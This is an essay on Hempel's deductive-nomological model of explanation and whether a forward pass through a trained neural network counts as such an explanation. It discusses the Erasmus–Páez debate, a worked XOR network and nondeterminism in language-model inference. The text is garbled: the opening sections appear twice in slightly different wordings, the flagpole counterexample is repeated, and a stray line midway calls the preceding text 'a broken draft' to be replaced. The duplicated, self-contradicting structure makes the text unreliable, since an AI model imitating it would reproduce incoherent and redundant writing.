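# Deductive-nomological explanation and the behaviour of trained neural networks

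## What does a deductive-nomological explanation require?

A deductive-nomological (DN) explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the fact to be explained and whose premises include at least one law of nature. It is called "deductive" because the conclusion must follow from the premises by logic alone, and "nomological" from the Greek *nomos*, meaning law. The philosopher Carl Hempel developed the model in papers published between 1942 and 1965, the best known of them written with Paul Oppenheim, and for a time it was the standard view of scientific explanation. Critics began to produce counterexamples in the late 1950s, and most philosophers of science no longer regard the model as a full account of explanation.

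The deductive-nomological account has since found new readers among people who study neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. The rules by which such a program labels a picture or answers a question come from training on data, not from a programmer, and they take the form of millions or billions of numbers. Someone who has all the numbers can calculate what the program will do without being able to say why. Whether a deduction from laws could explain this depends on what such a deduction must contain and on which fact about the network is to be explained.

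### The schema and its conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, called the sentence that describes the phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. The explanans contains general laws and statements of particular conditions, so that the whole argument has this shape:

- L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
- C1, C2, …, Ck (particular conditions)
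- therefore E (the explanandum)

Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops a little, then climbs fast. The conditions in the explanation include the thermometer being a glass tube partly filled with mercury and its having just gone into hot water. The laws are those of the thermal expansion of glass and of mercury, together with a general statement that glass conducts heat poorly. The sequence follows from these conditions and laws. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens while the mercury keeps its old volume, and the level falls. Once the heat gets through, the mercury expands too, and the level rises because mercury's coefficient of expansion is considerably larger than that of glass.

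Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them.
3. The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. The sentences of the explanans must be true.

A deductive-nomological explanation differs from other valid arguments because its premises must include at least one law without which the conclusion would not follow. In the thermometer case, the initial drop in the mercury no longer follows without the statement that glass conducts heat poorly, since the mercury might then warm as quickly as the tube. Statements of particular conditions are optional. Astronomers, for example, can derive the regular motions of double stars from the laws of celestial mechanics alone. Premises that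 entail an observable fact automatically have empirical content, because that fact is a testable consequence.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong confirmation instead of truth, but decided against it. Under that weaker condition, an account that fitted the early evidence but was refuted by later evidence would have been a correct explanation at first and then stopped being one. They thought that people would ordinarily say the account had never been correct.

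Few everyday explanations come close to this standard. When people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed, they cite no law and omit most of the conditions needed to derive the accident. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such explanations as incomplete. Sometimes the missing premises are obvious, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put into hot tea. In other cases nobody can supply them, and the explanation then indicates at best a correlation and a direction for further research.

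Laws can themselves be explained this way. For example, Galileo's law of free fall follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth. But the philosopher Wesley Salmon points out in *The First Decade (1948-57)* that Hempel and Oppenheim meant their conditions to cover the explanation of regularities but gave an exact account only for particular events.

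### Which generalisations are laws

Hempel also never managed to define what a law is, a problem he called "highly recalcitrant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats his illustration. The fact that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps explain why a particular sample of gas expanded, but even if all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, that doesn't explain why one of them is.

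Roughly, a law-like statement is a general statement that supports claims about cases nobody has observed, rather than only summing up particular cases. A law is a law-like statement that is true. It is hard to say what gives a statement this power, as a pair of examples from Salmon shows. Suppose that no gold sphere anywhere has a mass above 100,000 kg, and that no sphere of enriched uranium does either. Both statements have the same logical form, are equally unlimited in scope, and refer to no particular object. But only the uranium statement is a law, because uranium reaches its critical mass at a few kilograms, while a gold sphere that large is physically possible. One can distinguish the two by noting that the uranium statement supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried to make such a sphere, but this makes the account of laws circular, because claims about what would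 happen themselves depend on laws.

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to keep names of particular things out of fundamental laws. Galileo's law mentions the earth and Kepler's laws mention the solar system, so Hempel and Oppenheim accepted them only as derived laws, which follow from fundamental ones. A generalisation about one trained network also refers to a particular thing, so on their view it could be a law only if it followed from fundamental laws.

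Outside physics, the standard is even harder to meet. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sex cell. The law has known exceptions, but biologists still use it in explanations. Some philosophers conclude that explanation does not require laws, and others that the criteria for counting as a law were too strict.

### Statistical laws and the symmetry thesis

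Some laws are statistical, and Hempel later added a counterpart to the deductive-nomological model to cover them. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, compares two of Hempel's simplest examples. A crystal of rock salt turns a Bunsen flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do so. John Jones was almost certain to recover quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. With "almost all" in place of "all", the conclusion no longer follows deductively, because both premises about Jones could be true and he could still be ill.

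Hempel called an explanation of this kind inductive-statistical (IS). In an IS explanation, a statistical law makes the explanandum highly probable. If the chance of recovery on penicillin were below one half, the penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery, even though he did recover. Adding a premise can undermine an IS explanation, whereas it never invalidates a valid deduction. If we learn that Jones has a strain that resists penicillin, for example, we lose our grounds for expecting a quick recovery, although every earlier premise remains true. Hempel therefore required an IS explanation to include all the relevant knowledge available. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) counts this condition, called "maximal specificity", among the chief features of his account.

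However, one can deduce probabilities by deriving a narrower statistical law from a more general one. Hempel classed such derivations separately as deductive-statistical. A physicist may thus be able to deduce the probability that an atom will decay within the hour without being able to deduce that it will decay.

For Hempel, both DN and IS explanations show that the phenomenon was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. The same argument can therefore be an explanation, if E has already happened and someone supplies the premises afterwards, or a prediction, if someone has the premises first and derives E from them. This is the symmetry thesis. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Salmon follows Hempel in splitting it into two claims, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and that every prediction deduced from laws explains what it predicts. "Prediction"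 must mean any inference from the known to the unknown here, because Hempel declined to require that the conditions come before the event.

### The counterexamples

When the sun is at elevation θ, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ on level ground. Given that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce s from h and θ, and the deduction explains the length of the shadow. The same law lets us deduce the height of the pole from s and θ, since h = s × tan θ. This second deduction meets the four conditions just as well, but hardly anybody would accept that the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole.

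The example of hexed salt raises a different problem. A witch touches a sample of table salt with her wand to hex it. All hexed table salt dissolves in water, so the sample dissolved when it was put in water. The argument is valid, the generalisation has no exceptions, and the premises are true, at least if touching salt with a wand counts as hexing it, but the hex has nothing to do with why the sample dissolved.

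Michael Scriven devised the case of a mayor with paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. He held that the mayor's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis. But only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the syphilis did not make the mayor's paresis probable, and nobody could have predicted it from that premise.

The flagpole and salt deductions satisfy every condition but fail to explain, so the conditions are not sufficient. They also count against the claim that whatever predicts an event explains it. Salmon adds that sailors before Newton could deduce high water from the correlation between the moon and the tides but had no explanation of the tides. Paresis threatens the claim that whatever explains an event could have predicted it. I would call it the weaker counterexample, except that people do accept syphilis as an explanation. A defender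 can still reply that they accept it as part of an explanation, as they do the burst tyre, and that the full explanation would cite whatever distinguishes the few syphilis patients who develop paresis.

A flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ on level ground when the sun is at elevation θ. We can deduce s from h, θ and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. We can also use the same law to deduce the pole's height from s and θ, since h = s × tan θ. This second deduction also meets the four conditions, but hardly anybody would accept that the shadow's length explains the pole's height.

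The text above is a broken draft: it repeats a paragraph and slips into the first person. The complete section below replaces it.

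## What does a deductive-nomological explanation require?

A deductive-nomological (DN) explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the fact to be explained and whose premises include at least one law of nature. It is "deductive" because the conclusion must follow from the premises by logic alone, and "nomological" comes from the Greek *nomos*, law. The philosopher Carl Hempel developed the model in papers published between 1942 and 1965, the best known of them written with Paul Oppenheim, and for a time it was the standard view of scientific explanation. Critics began to produce counterexamples in the late 1950s, and most philosophers of science no longer regard the model as a full account of explanation.

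The deductive-nomological account now also interests people who study neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence. Training on data, rather than a programmer, produces the rules by which a network labels a picture or answers a question, in the form of millions or billions of numbers. Someone who has all these numbers can calculate what the network will do and still be unable to say why. Whether a deduction from laws could explain why depends on what such a deduction must contain and on which fact about the network is to be explained.

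### The schema and its conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, called the sentence that describes the phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. The explanans contains general laws and, usually, statements of particular conditions, so that the whole argument has this shape:

- L1, L2, …, Lr (general laws)
- C1, C2, …, Ck (particular conditions)
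- therefore E (the explanandum)

Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops a little, then climbs fast. The conditions that help explain this include the facts that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it has just gone into hot water. The laws are those of the thermal expansion of glass and of mercury, and a general statement that glass conducts heat poorly. The sequence follows from these conditions and laws. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens while the mercury's volume stays the same, and the level falls. Once heat reaches the mercury, it expands too, and the level rises because mercury's coefficient of expansion is considerably larger than that of glass.

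Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions on a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans must contain general laws, and the derivation must need them.
3. The explanans must have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. The sentences of the explanans must be true.

A DN explanation differs from other sound arguments in that its derivation must depend on a law. In the thermometer case, without the statement that glass conducts heat poorly, the initial drop no longer follows, since the mercury might then warm as quickly as the tube. Statements of particular conditions are optional. Astronomers, for example, can derive the regular motions of double stars from the laws of celestial mechanics alone. The deduction also guarantees that the premises have empirical content, because premises that entail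 an observable fact have at least one testable consequence.

Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring an explanation's premises to be strongly confirmed rather than true, but decided against it. Under that weaker requirement, an account that fitted the early evidence but was later refuted would have been a correct explanation until it was refuted. They thought this conflicted with ordinary usage, in which such an account was never correct.

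Few everyday explanations come near this standard. When people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed, they cite no law and omit most of the conditions needed to derive the accident. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such explanations as incomplete. Sometimes the missing premises are obvious, as when someone says that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was put into hot tea. In other cases nobody can supply them, and the explanation indicates at best a correlation and a direction for further research.

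A deductive-nomological explanation can also explain a law. For example, Galileo's law of free fall follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth. However, the philosopher Wesley Salmon points out in *The First Decade (1948-57)* that Hempel and Oppenheim meant their conditions to cover explanations of regularities but gave an exact account only for particular events.

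### Which generalisations are laws

Hempel never managed to define what counts as a law, a problem he called "highly recalcitrant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats his example of the difference between a law and an accidental generalisation. We can explain why a sample of gas expanded partly by citing the law that all gases expand when heated under constant pressure, but we can't explain why a member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald by saying that all its members are, even if that is true.

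Roughly, a law-like statement is a general statement that not only sums up particular cases but also supports claims about cases nobody has observed. A law is a law-like statement that is true. It is hard to say what lets a statement support such claims, as a pair of examples from Salmon shows. Suppose that no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kg, and that no sphere of enriched uranium does either. The two statements have the same logical form and equally unlimited scope, and neither mentions a particular object. Yet only the uranium statement is a law, because uranium reaches its critical mass at a few kilograms, whereas nothing in physics forbids the gold sphere. We can distinguish them by saying that the uranium statement supports a claim about what would happen if someone tried to make such a sphere, but to know which statements support such claims, we already have to know which are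 laws.

Hempel and Oppenheim wanted to keep names of particular things out of fundamental laws. They accepted Galileo's law, which mentions the earth, and Kepler's laws, which mention the solar system, only as derived laws, which follow from fundamental ones. A generalisation about one trained network also refers to a particular thing, so on their view it could serve as a law only if it followed from more general laws.

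The standard is even harder to meet outside physics. According to Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two forms of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sex cell. The law has known exceptions, but biologists still use it to explain things. Some philosophers conclude that explanations don't need laws, and others that the criteria for being a law were too strict.

### Statistical laws and the symmetry thesis

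Hempel later added a counterpart to deductive-nomological explanation for laws that hold only in most cases. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, compares two of Hempel's simplest examples. A crystal of rock salt turns a Bunsen flame yellow because it is a sodium salt and all sodium salts do so. John Jones was almost certain to recover quickly from a streptococcus infection because he received penicillin and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. With "almost all" in place of "all", the conclusion no longer follows deductively, because both premises about Jones could be true and he could still be ill.

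Hempel called an explanation inductive-statistical (IS) when it uses a statistical law to show that the explanandum was highly probable. If the chance of recovery on penicillin were below one half, the penicillin would not explain Jones's recovery, even though he did recover. New information can undermine an IS explanation while all its premises remain true, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. For example, if we learn that Jones has a penicillin-resistant strain, we no longer have good reason to expect a quick recovery. Hempel therefore required an IS explanation to take into account all the relevant knowledge available. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes this requirement of "maximal specificity" in its history of the subject.

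One can also deduce a probability, since a general statistical law may entail a narrower one. Hempel classed such derivations separately, as deductive-statistical. A physicist may be able to deduce the probability that an atom will decay within the hour without being able to deduce that it will decay.

For Hempel, DN and IS explanations both show that the phenomenon was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. Explanation and prediction are therefore the same argument at different times. The argument is an explanation if someone supplies the premises after E has happened, and a prediction if someone has the premises first and derives E from them. Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, follows Hempel in splitting this symmetry thesis into two claims: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every prediction deduced from laws explains what it predicts.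 "Prediction" here has to mean any inference from the known to the unknown, because Hempel declined to require that the conditions come before the event.

### The counterexamples and what survived them

A flagpole of height h, with the sun at elevation θ, casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ on level ground. Given that light travels in straight lines, anyone who knows h and θ can deduce s, and the deduction explains the length of the shadow. By the same law, anyone who knows s and θ can deduce the height of the pole, h = s × tan θ. This deduction also meets the four conditions, but hardly anybody would accept that the length of the shadow explains the height of the pole.

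The example of hexed salt raises a different problem for the deductive-nomological account. A witch hexes a sample of table salt by touching it with her wand, and the sample dissolves when put in water. The proposed explanation is that all hexed table salt dissolves in water and this sample was hexed. The argument is valid and the generalisation has no exceptions, but the hex had nothing to do with the salt dissolving.

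Michael Scriven devised another case, in which a mayor has paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. Scriven held that the mayor's earlier syphilis explains the paresis. But only a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the premise that he had syphilis does not make the illness probable, and nobody could have predicted it from that premise.

The flagpole and salt deductions satisfy every condition but fail to explain, so the conditions are not sufficient. They also count against the claim that whatever predicts explains. Salmon adds that sailors before Newton could deduce high tide from the known correlation between the moon and the tides, but could not explain the tides. The paresis example challenges the converse claim, that whatever explains could have predicted, though it is arguably the weaker case. A defender can reply that syphilis is only part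 of an explanation, like the burst tyre, and that the full explanation would cite whatever distinguishes the few people with syphilis who develop paresis.

Many critics concluded that the account was missing causation. The pole causes the shadow and not the reverse, and the hex causes nothing. Hempel could not simply require causes, because he hoped to define causes in terms of laws. Scriven doubted that explanations need laws at all. Saying that an inkwell tipped over because somebody's knee hit the desk seems to be enough to explain it. Hempel answered that anyone who says this tacitly asserts a law connecting knocks with spills. Scriven held that a law, if anyone asks for it, justifies the explanation but is not part of it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, observes that no theory has won universal agreement since, though many philosophers now start from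 causes, as in the accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) surveys.

Deduction from laws remains appealing in physics. From Newton's laws, the masses of the sun and Mars, and the present position and velocity of each, an astronomer can deduce where Mars will be on a later date. (Strictly applied, the truth condition is a difficulty even here, since Newton's theory is an approximation to general relativity.) The counterexamples show that an explanation needs more than a valid derivation from a law, but they don't make such a derivation less desirable. Its author must state every premise, it extends to cases nobody has observed, and it helps people anticipate events and sometimes control them, which is why Hempel and Oppenheim thought explanation was important. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Douglas keeps this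 link between explanation and prediction without the symmetry thesis by treating explanations as tools for generating new predictions.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. The calculation runs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit using this function receives the numbers 3 and 1, and has weights of 0.5 and −2 and a constant of zero. The sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were −1, it would pass on 0.5.

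These results, the activations, are the input to the next layer. A layer turns its input x into φ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and φ is the fixed function. Training adjusts both the weights and the constants. The calculation from input to output is called a forward pass, and it does not change the weights. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs another forward pass.

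The weights start out as random numbers. Training then adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∇L(w(old))

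Here ∇L is the list of those rates of change, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a small batch of examples. The random seed is the number from which the computer generates its random choices, so it fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The training set-up consists of the random seed, the architecture (the plan of the layers), the data, the loss function, the learning rule and the hyperparameters (settings such as η that the designers choose).

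### A single output, a general behaviour, and its origin in training

Holmberg's *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) reports a small study in which an image classifier labelled a picture of a horse "great dane". "Horse" was not among the thousand labels it could give. At least three facts about this case need explaining.

If the question is why a network gave a particular label to a particular picture, the explanandum is a single output, the result of one forward pass on one input. If the question is why the network gives the names of large dogs to pictures of horses in general, the explanandum is a general behaviour of the trained model, which extends to pictures nobody has yet taken. The weights can be among the premises in both cases. A third question is why training on a given set of photographs produced a network that labels horses as dogs rather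 than, say, zebras. An explanation of this has to start from the training set-up, and the weights are among the things it must derive.

Räz makes a similar division by asking what an explanation explains and what it uses to do so. For example, a trained model may explain one output, while the model and the optimisation procedure together may explain the function it has learned. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the decisions of such systems understandable, more often contrast "local" explanations of one prediction with "global" explanations of a whole model, which leaves out training.

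A complete description of the function that a network computes entails every output, as Räz notes, but a finite list of outputs entails a general behaviour only if it covers every possible input. Deducing a particular fact from a general one can still be unsatisfying as an explanation. Sylvain Bromberger, whose work on why-questions Salmon discusses, asked why this live oak keeps its leaves in winter. He thought "All live oaks do" was a proper response, but one that rejects the question rather than answering it. Someone who asks why a network classified this horse as a Great Dane may likewise feel that "the network does that with horses" doesn't answer the question.

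### Explaining a network and explaining with one

These are all facts about a network. Scientists also use networks to investigate other things, such as a disease or the climate. The explanandum is then something in the world, and the network is one of the tools used to explain it. Räz distinguishes understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model in this way, and the distinction is easy to overlook in discussions of Hempel.

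Holmberg adopts DN explanation as a standard for judging methods that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. He then argues that a network acquires its function from data by induction, with no falsifiable theory behind it, so it cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation. If that argument works, it shows that the network offers no DN explanation of animals, but it leaves open whether a person could give a DN explanation of the network's output. The paper's study, in which eight students and two researchers tried five highlighting methods, found the evidence from those methods vague, which is a result about the methods.

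Mattioli and colleagues draw a broader parallel between philosophy and AI. Philosophers moved from deductive to statistical models of explanation, and AI moved from expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program whose advice followed from explicit rules, to learned models that researchers explain by statistical approximation. But philosophers wanted to allow for a world that might be indeterministic, whereas researchers approximate a forward pass because it involves too much ordinary arithmetic for anyone to follow. They often base their explanation on a simpler model fitted to the network's behaviour. Where the simpler model differs from the network, a premise that equates the two is false, and the resulting argument fails Hempel and Oppenheim's truth condition, however helpful people find it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose criticism Räz reports, objects to such explanations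 for much the same reason and recommends using models simple enough to explain without an approximation.

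## Does calculating an output from the weights explain it?

The obvious way to avoid the false premise of a simplified model is to calculate the output with the network's own forward pass, applying all the weights to the numbers that encode one input. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that this calculation already gives a deductive-nomological explanation of the output, however many weights it involves. One critic replies that the calculation contains no law and that nobody could check its premises. Another grants that it meets Hempel's conditions, but points to a rival account of explanation under which it does not explain the output.

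### Whether complexity can spoil an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues write about medical AI, where doctors and patients want reasons for a diagnosis. Many researchers believe that more accurate systems tend to be less explainable, because hard diagnostic problems call for large networks, which are harder to explain. If that were so, and if people could assess the trustworthiness only of systems they could explain, then nobody could assess the trustworthiness of a highly accurate system. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. They attribute the problem to a confusion between explaining something and understanding it.

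Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. In a DN explanation, a law L and some observations E together entail x. If L is replaced with several more detailed laws that jointly entail it, x still follows, and the premises still include laws. Their example is a steel bearing that moves across a flat table when someone brings a magnet near. One can explain this by the law that magnets attract ferrous metals, or by the laws of motion and the law for the total force on the bearing, together with the friction of the table and the distance to the magnet. The second account is harder to follow, but it still explains the movement.

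The argument works because none of Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions limits the length of a deduction. But it only shows that a DN explanation remains one when it gets longer. Erasmus and colleagues use an example to address whether the calculation inside a large network is a DN explanation in the first place.

Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained an 18-layer image classifier, ResNet-18, to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. They used 41,479 mammograms for training and 8,977 for testing. The network's grades (fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense) matched expert assessment 77% of the time in the test and 90% of the time in later clinical use.

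The explanandum is that the system put image I into class c. The explanans lists the architecture, every weight, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system assigns an image to the most probable class. Erasmus and colleagues count this rule, and the way the weights produce the output value, as the law-like premises. (They explain the classifier's accuracy separately, with an IS explanation.) Their wording also includes "the output value c" in the explanans. That must be a slip, or a loose way of referring to the raw scores, because c is what the argument has to derive, and any statement follows trivially from itself. Without c among the premises, the argument is a long calculation with a definite result.

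They offer this as an explanation-sketch, Hempel's term for an outline that somebody would still have to fill in. They accept that hardly anyone would understand the full version. On their view, understanding requires an explanation plus something that depends on the person. They cite the philosopher Henk de Regt, for whom a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. An engineer may be able to do this when a radiologist can't. Complexity can therefore prevent understanding, but not explanation. They give the comparison of the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, which is too long for anyone to hold in mind. They use "interpret" to mean turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for instance by covering fewer cases or finding a shorter deduction.

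### A derivation small enough to do by hand

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows what such a deduction contains. It uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common function that replaces negative sums with zero.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

The weights on the inputs are all 1, the constants are 0 and −1, and the weights on the two hidden units are 1 and −2. For the input (1,1), the forward pass goes as follows:

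1. x1 + x2 = 2, so h1 = ReLU(2) = 2.
2. x1 + x2 − 1 = 1, so h2 = ReLU(1) = 1.
3. y = 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

The same steps give the output for the other combinations of 0 and 1.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs the network computes "exclusive or" (XOR), returning 1 when exactly one input is 1. It is easy to see how it does this. The unit h1 counts the ones, and h2 is above zero only when both inputs are 1, in which case subtracting h2 twice cancels the count. A forward pass through the mammogram classifier uses much the same kind of steps, but with millions of weights, and nobody can see at a glance how it produces the output "dense".

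The deduction is valid, and its premises describe the network correctly. Hempel and Oppenheim's second condition also requires the premises to include a general law that the derivation needs, and it isn't obvious which premise is that law.

### Which premise is the law?

The weights are one candidate for the law. A single weight is a poor one, since "the weight on h2 is −2" describes one number in one network. Together, however, the weights yield a statement with a more general form: for all x1 and x2, this network returns ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Erasmus and colleagues use a similar statement in another of their examples, a network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. They treat its function, h(x) = |x|, as the "law" (the quotation marks are theirs) and the inputs as the "observations".

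The formula for a particular network's output resembles a law because it supports claims about inputs that nobody has tried. But it refers to a particular thing, the network, so Hempel and Oppenheim would accept it only as a derived law. It would qualify if it followed from a more general law together with the weights, as Galileo's law follows from Newton's laws together with the earth's mass and radius. Anyone who wants to call the formula a law must therefore either supply that more general law or drop the restriction on particular things.

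The derivation needs the rules of arithmetic, which are general but have no empirical content, since no experiment could refute 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. If the premises contain only arithmetic and the definition of a function, the conclusion is a theorem about that function and would hold even if nobody had ever built a computer. Such a derivation fails Hempel and Oppenheim's third condition, which requires the explanans to have empirical content. A proof may explain a theorem in some other sense, but a hospital wants an explanation of an event, namely that a computer displayed the word "dense" on a certain day.

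To derive an event, the argument needs a premise that connects the formula with the machine. The premise is roughly that whenever a computer of a certain type runs a program on given numbers, it returns the result that the program's rules yield. This premise is general, it names no particular network, and an experiment could refute it. It also supports claims about runs that never took place. For example, if the weight on h2 had been −1, the machine would have returned 1 for the input (1,1), and the network would have computed "or" instead of "exclusive or". With this premise as the law, the descriptions of the weights, the program and the input are all statements of particular conditions.

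This choice also raises a problem, because Hempel and Oppenheim took deterministic laws to assert "general and unexceptional connections", and computers occasionally go wrong, as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The premise is then strictly false. One can add "if the machine works correctly", but if working correctly just means returning the right result, the premise becomes empty. It keeps its content only if one can define a working machine independently of its results, for instance by specifying its circuits and their operating conditions. The machine's behaviour should then follow from the physics of semiconductors, which would make the premise a derived law. Nobody writes out that derivation, though chip designers rely on parts of it.

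The law would be the same for the mammogram classifier, the XOR network and a program that calculates wages. Only the particular conditions would differ. Hempel's requirements allow this, since two planets also differ only in their particular conditions, but it means that an explanation of this kind cites no law about neural networks.

### Are the weights facts that anyone can know?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that the claim of Erasmus and his co-authors is either trivial or false. He considers it trivial if "explanation" just means whatever causes or states produce an output, whether or not anyone knows them, and false if an explanation has to be a true text that someone could give. Since Erasmus and his colleagues say they mean texts, they have to answer the charge that their claim is false.

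Páez's most direct objection is that a description of a trained model consists of many singular statements about weights. Hempel wrote that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data concerning particular instances", and Páez thinks this remark alone refutes the DN account of the classifier. He is right that a list of weights is not a law, which counts against how his opponents decide which statements serve as laws and which as conditions. But the objection does not affect the deduction if the weights are included among the conditions, since those are meant to be particular facts.

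Páez adds that a trained model is a custom-made tool with a single purpose, and that the features it uses often correspond to nothing outside its data. This is a good reason to doubt that a bank's network could yield a law linking income and age to loan decisions. It is less relevant to a law about how processors execute programs. Processors are also artefacts, though, and a strict follower of Hempel would want their behaviour derived from physics. Páez is not entirely consistent about generality. When he argues that theories of explanation for single events cannot explain a whole model, he compares a model to a law of nature, because it covers infinitely many input-output pairs. Later he writes that a trained model has nothing general about it. Both remarks contain some truth, since the function a model computes is general and its list of weights isn't, but they don't rule out the claim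 that the weights and a law about machines together entail general statements about the network.

Páez also objects that neural networks are opaque. In a linear system, one can consider the effect of each input separately. In a neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so, according to Páez, no single law-like statement can express how an input influences the output. This is true even of the XOR network. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output if x2 is 0 and lowers it if x2 is 1, so neither "x1 raises the output" nor "x1 lowers the output" is true in general. Yet the output follows from the premises in every case. Nonlinearity makes the network's behaviour hard to summarise and therefore harder to understand, but Erasmus and colleagues never claimed that their deduction would be understandable.

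Páez also holds that nobody can verify the weights, because there is no direct access to the hidden layers between input and output. Without knowing which weights produced the output, nobody could know that the explanation was true. He supports this by quoting a textbook definition of identifiability, which says that a model is identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Many networks are not identifiable. In the XOR network, for example, swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, changes no output. Doubling the weights going into h1 and halving the weight coming out of it also changes no output, since ReLU(2x1 + 2x2) ÷ 2 equals ReLU(x1 + x2). Nobody could distinguish these versions from a set of inputs and outputs, however large.

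But people who have the network can read its weights from a file, so they do not need to infer them from inputs and outputs. They can also record every hidden-layer activation during a forward pass with a few lines of code. Identifiability concerns what we can learn from data about unknown weights, and these weights are known. Someone who can only query a company's model over the internet is in the position that Páez describes and cannot give the explanation, although an engineer at the company could. Hempel and Oppenheim's fourth condition requires the premises to be true, but does not require every inquirer to be able to check them.

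### When the same prompt gives different answers

Páez also rules out deterministic laws linking inputs to outputs, because no class of inputs always leads to the correct decision and repetition sometimes leads to a different one. But the explanandum is the decision the network made, whether or not it was correct. On repetition, he says that a bank's choice of features, such as income and credit history, does not guarantee the same predictions from the same inputs. That is true of two networks trained separately on those features, but a single network with fixed weights computes a single function. Páez himself writes, when discussing statistical explanation, that the trained model "does not behave stochastically".

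People who use language models nevertheless often get different answers to the same question, usually because each next token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn at random. If the draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deduction can include the generator's starting state as one more condition. Without that state, one can deduce only the probability of each token. Users can also turn off the draw by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the program always picks the most probable token. The weights and the prompt should then determine the answer, but in practice it often still varies.

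*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment that shows how much a model's output can vary at temperature zero. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

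The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it rounds 1,234 back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,230. If it adds the two fours first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it rounds 1,238 to 1,240. A forward pass contains many long sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in one of these sums can change which is more probable, and every later token then follows a different text.

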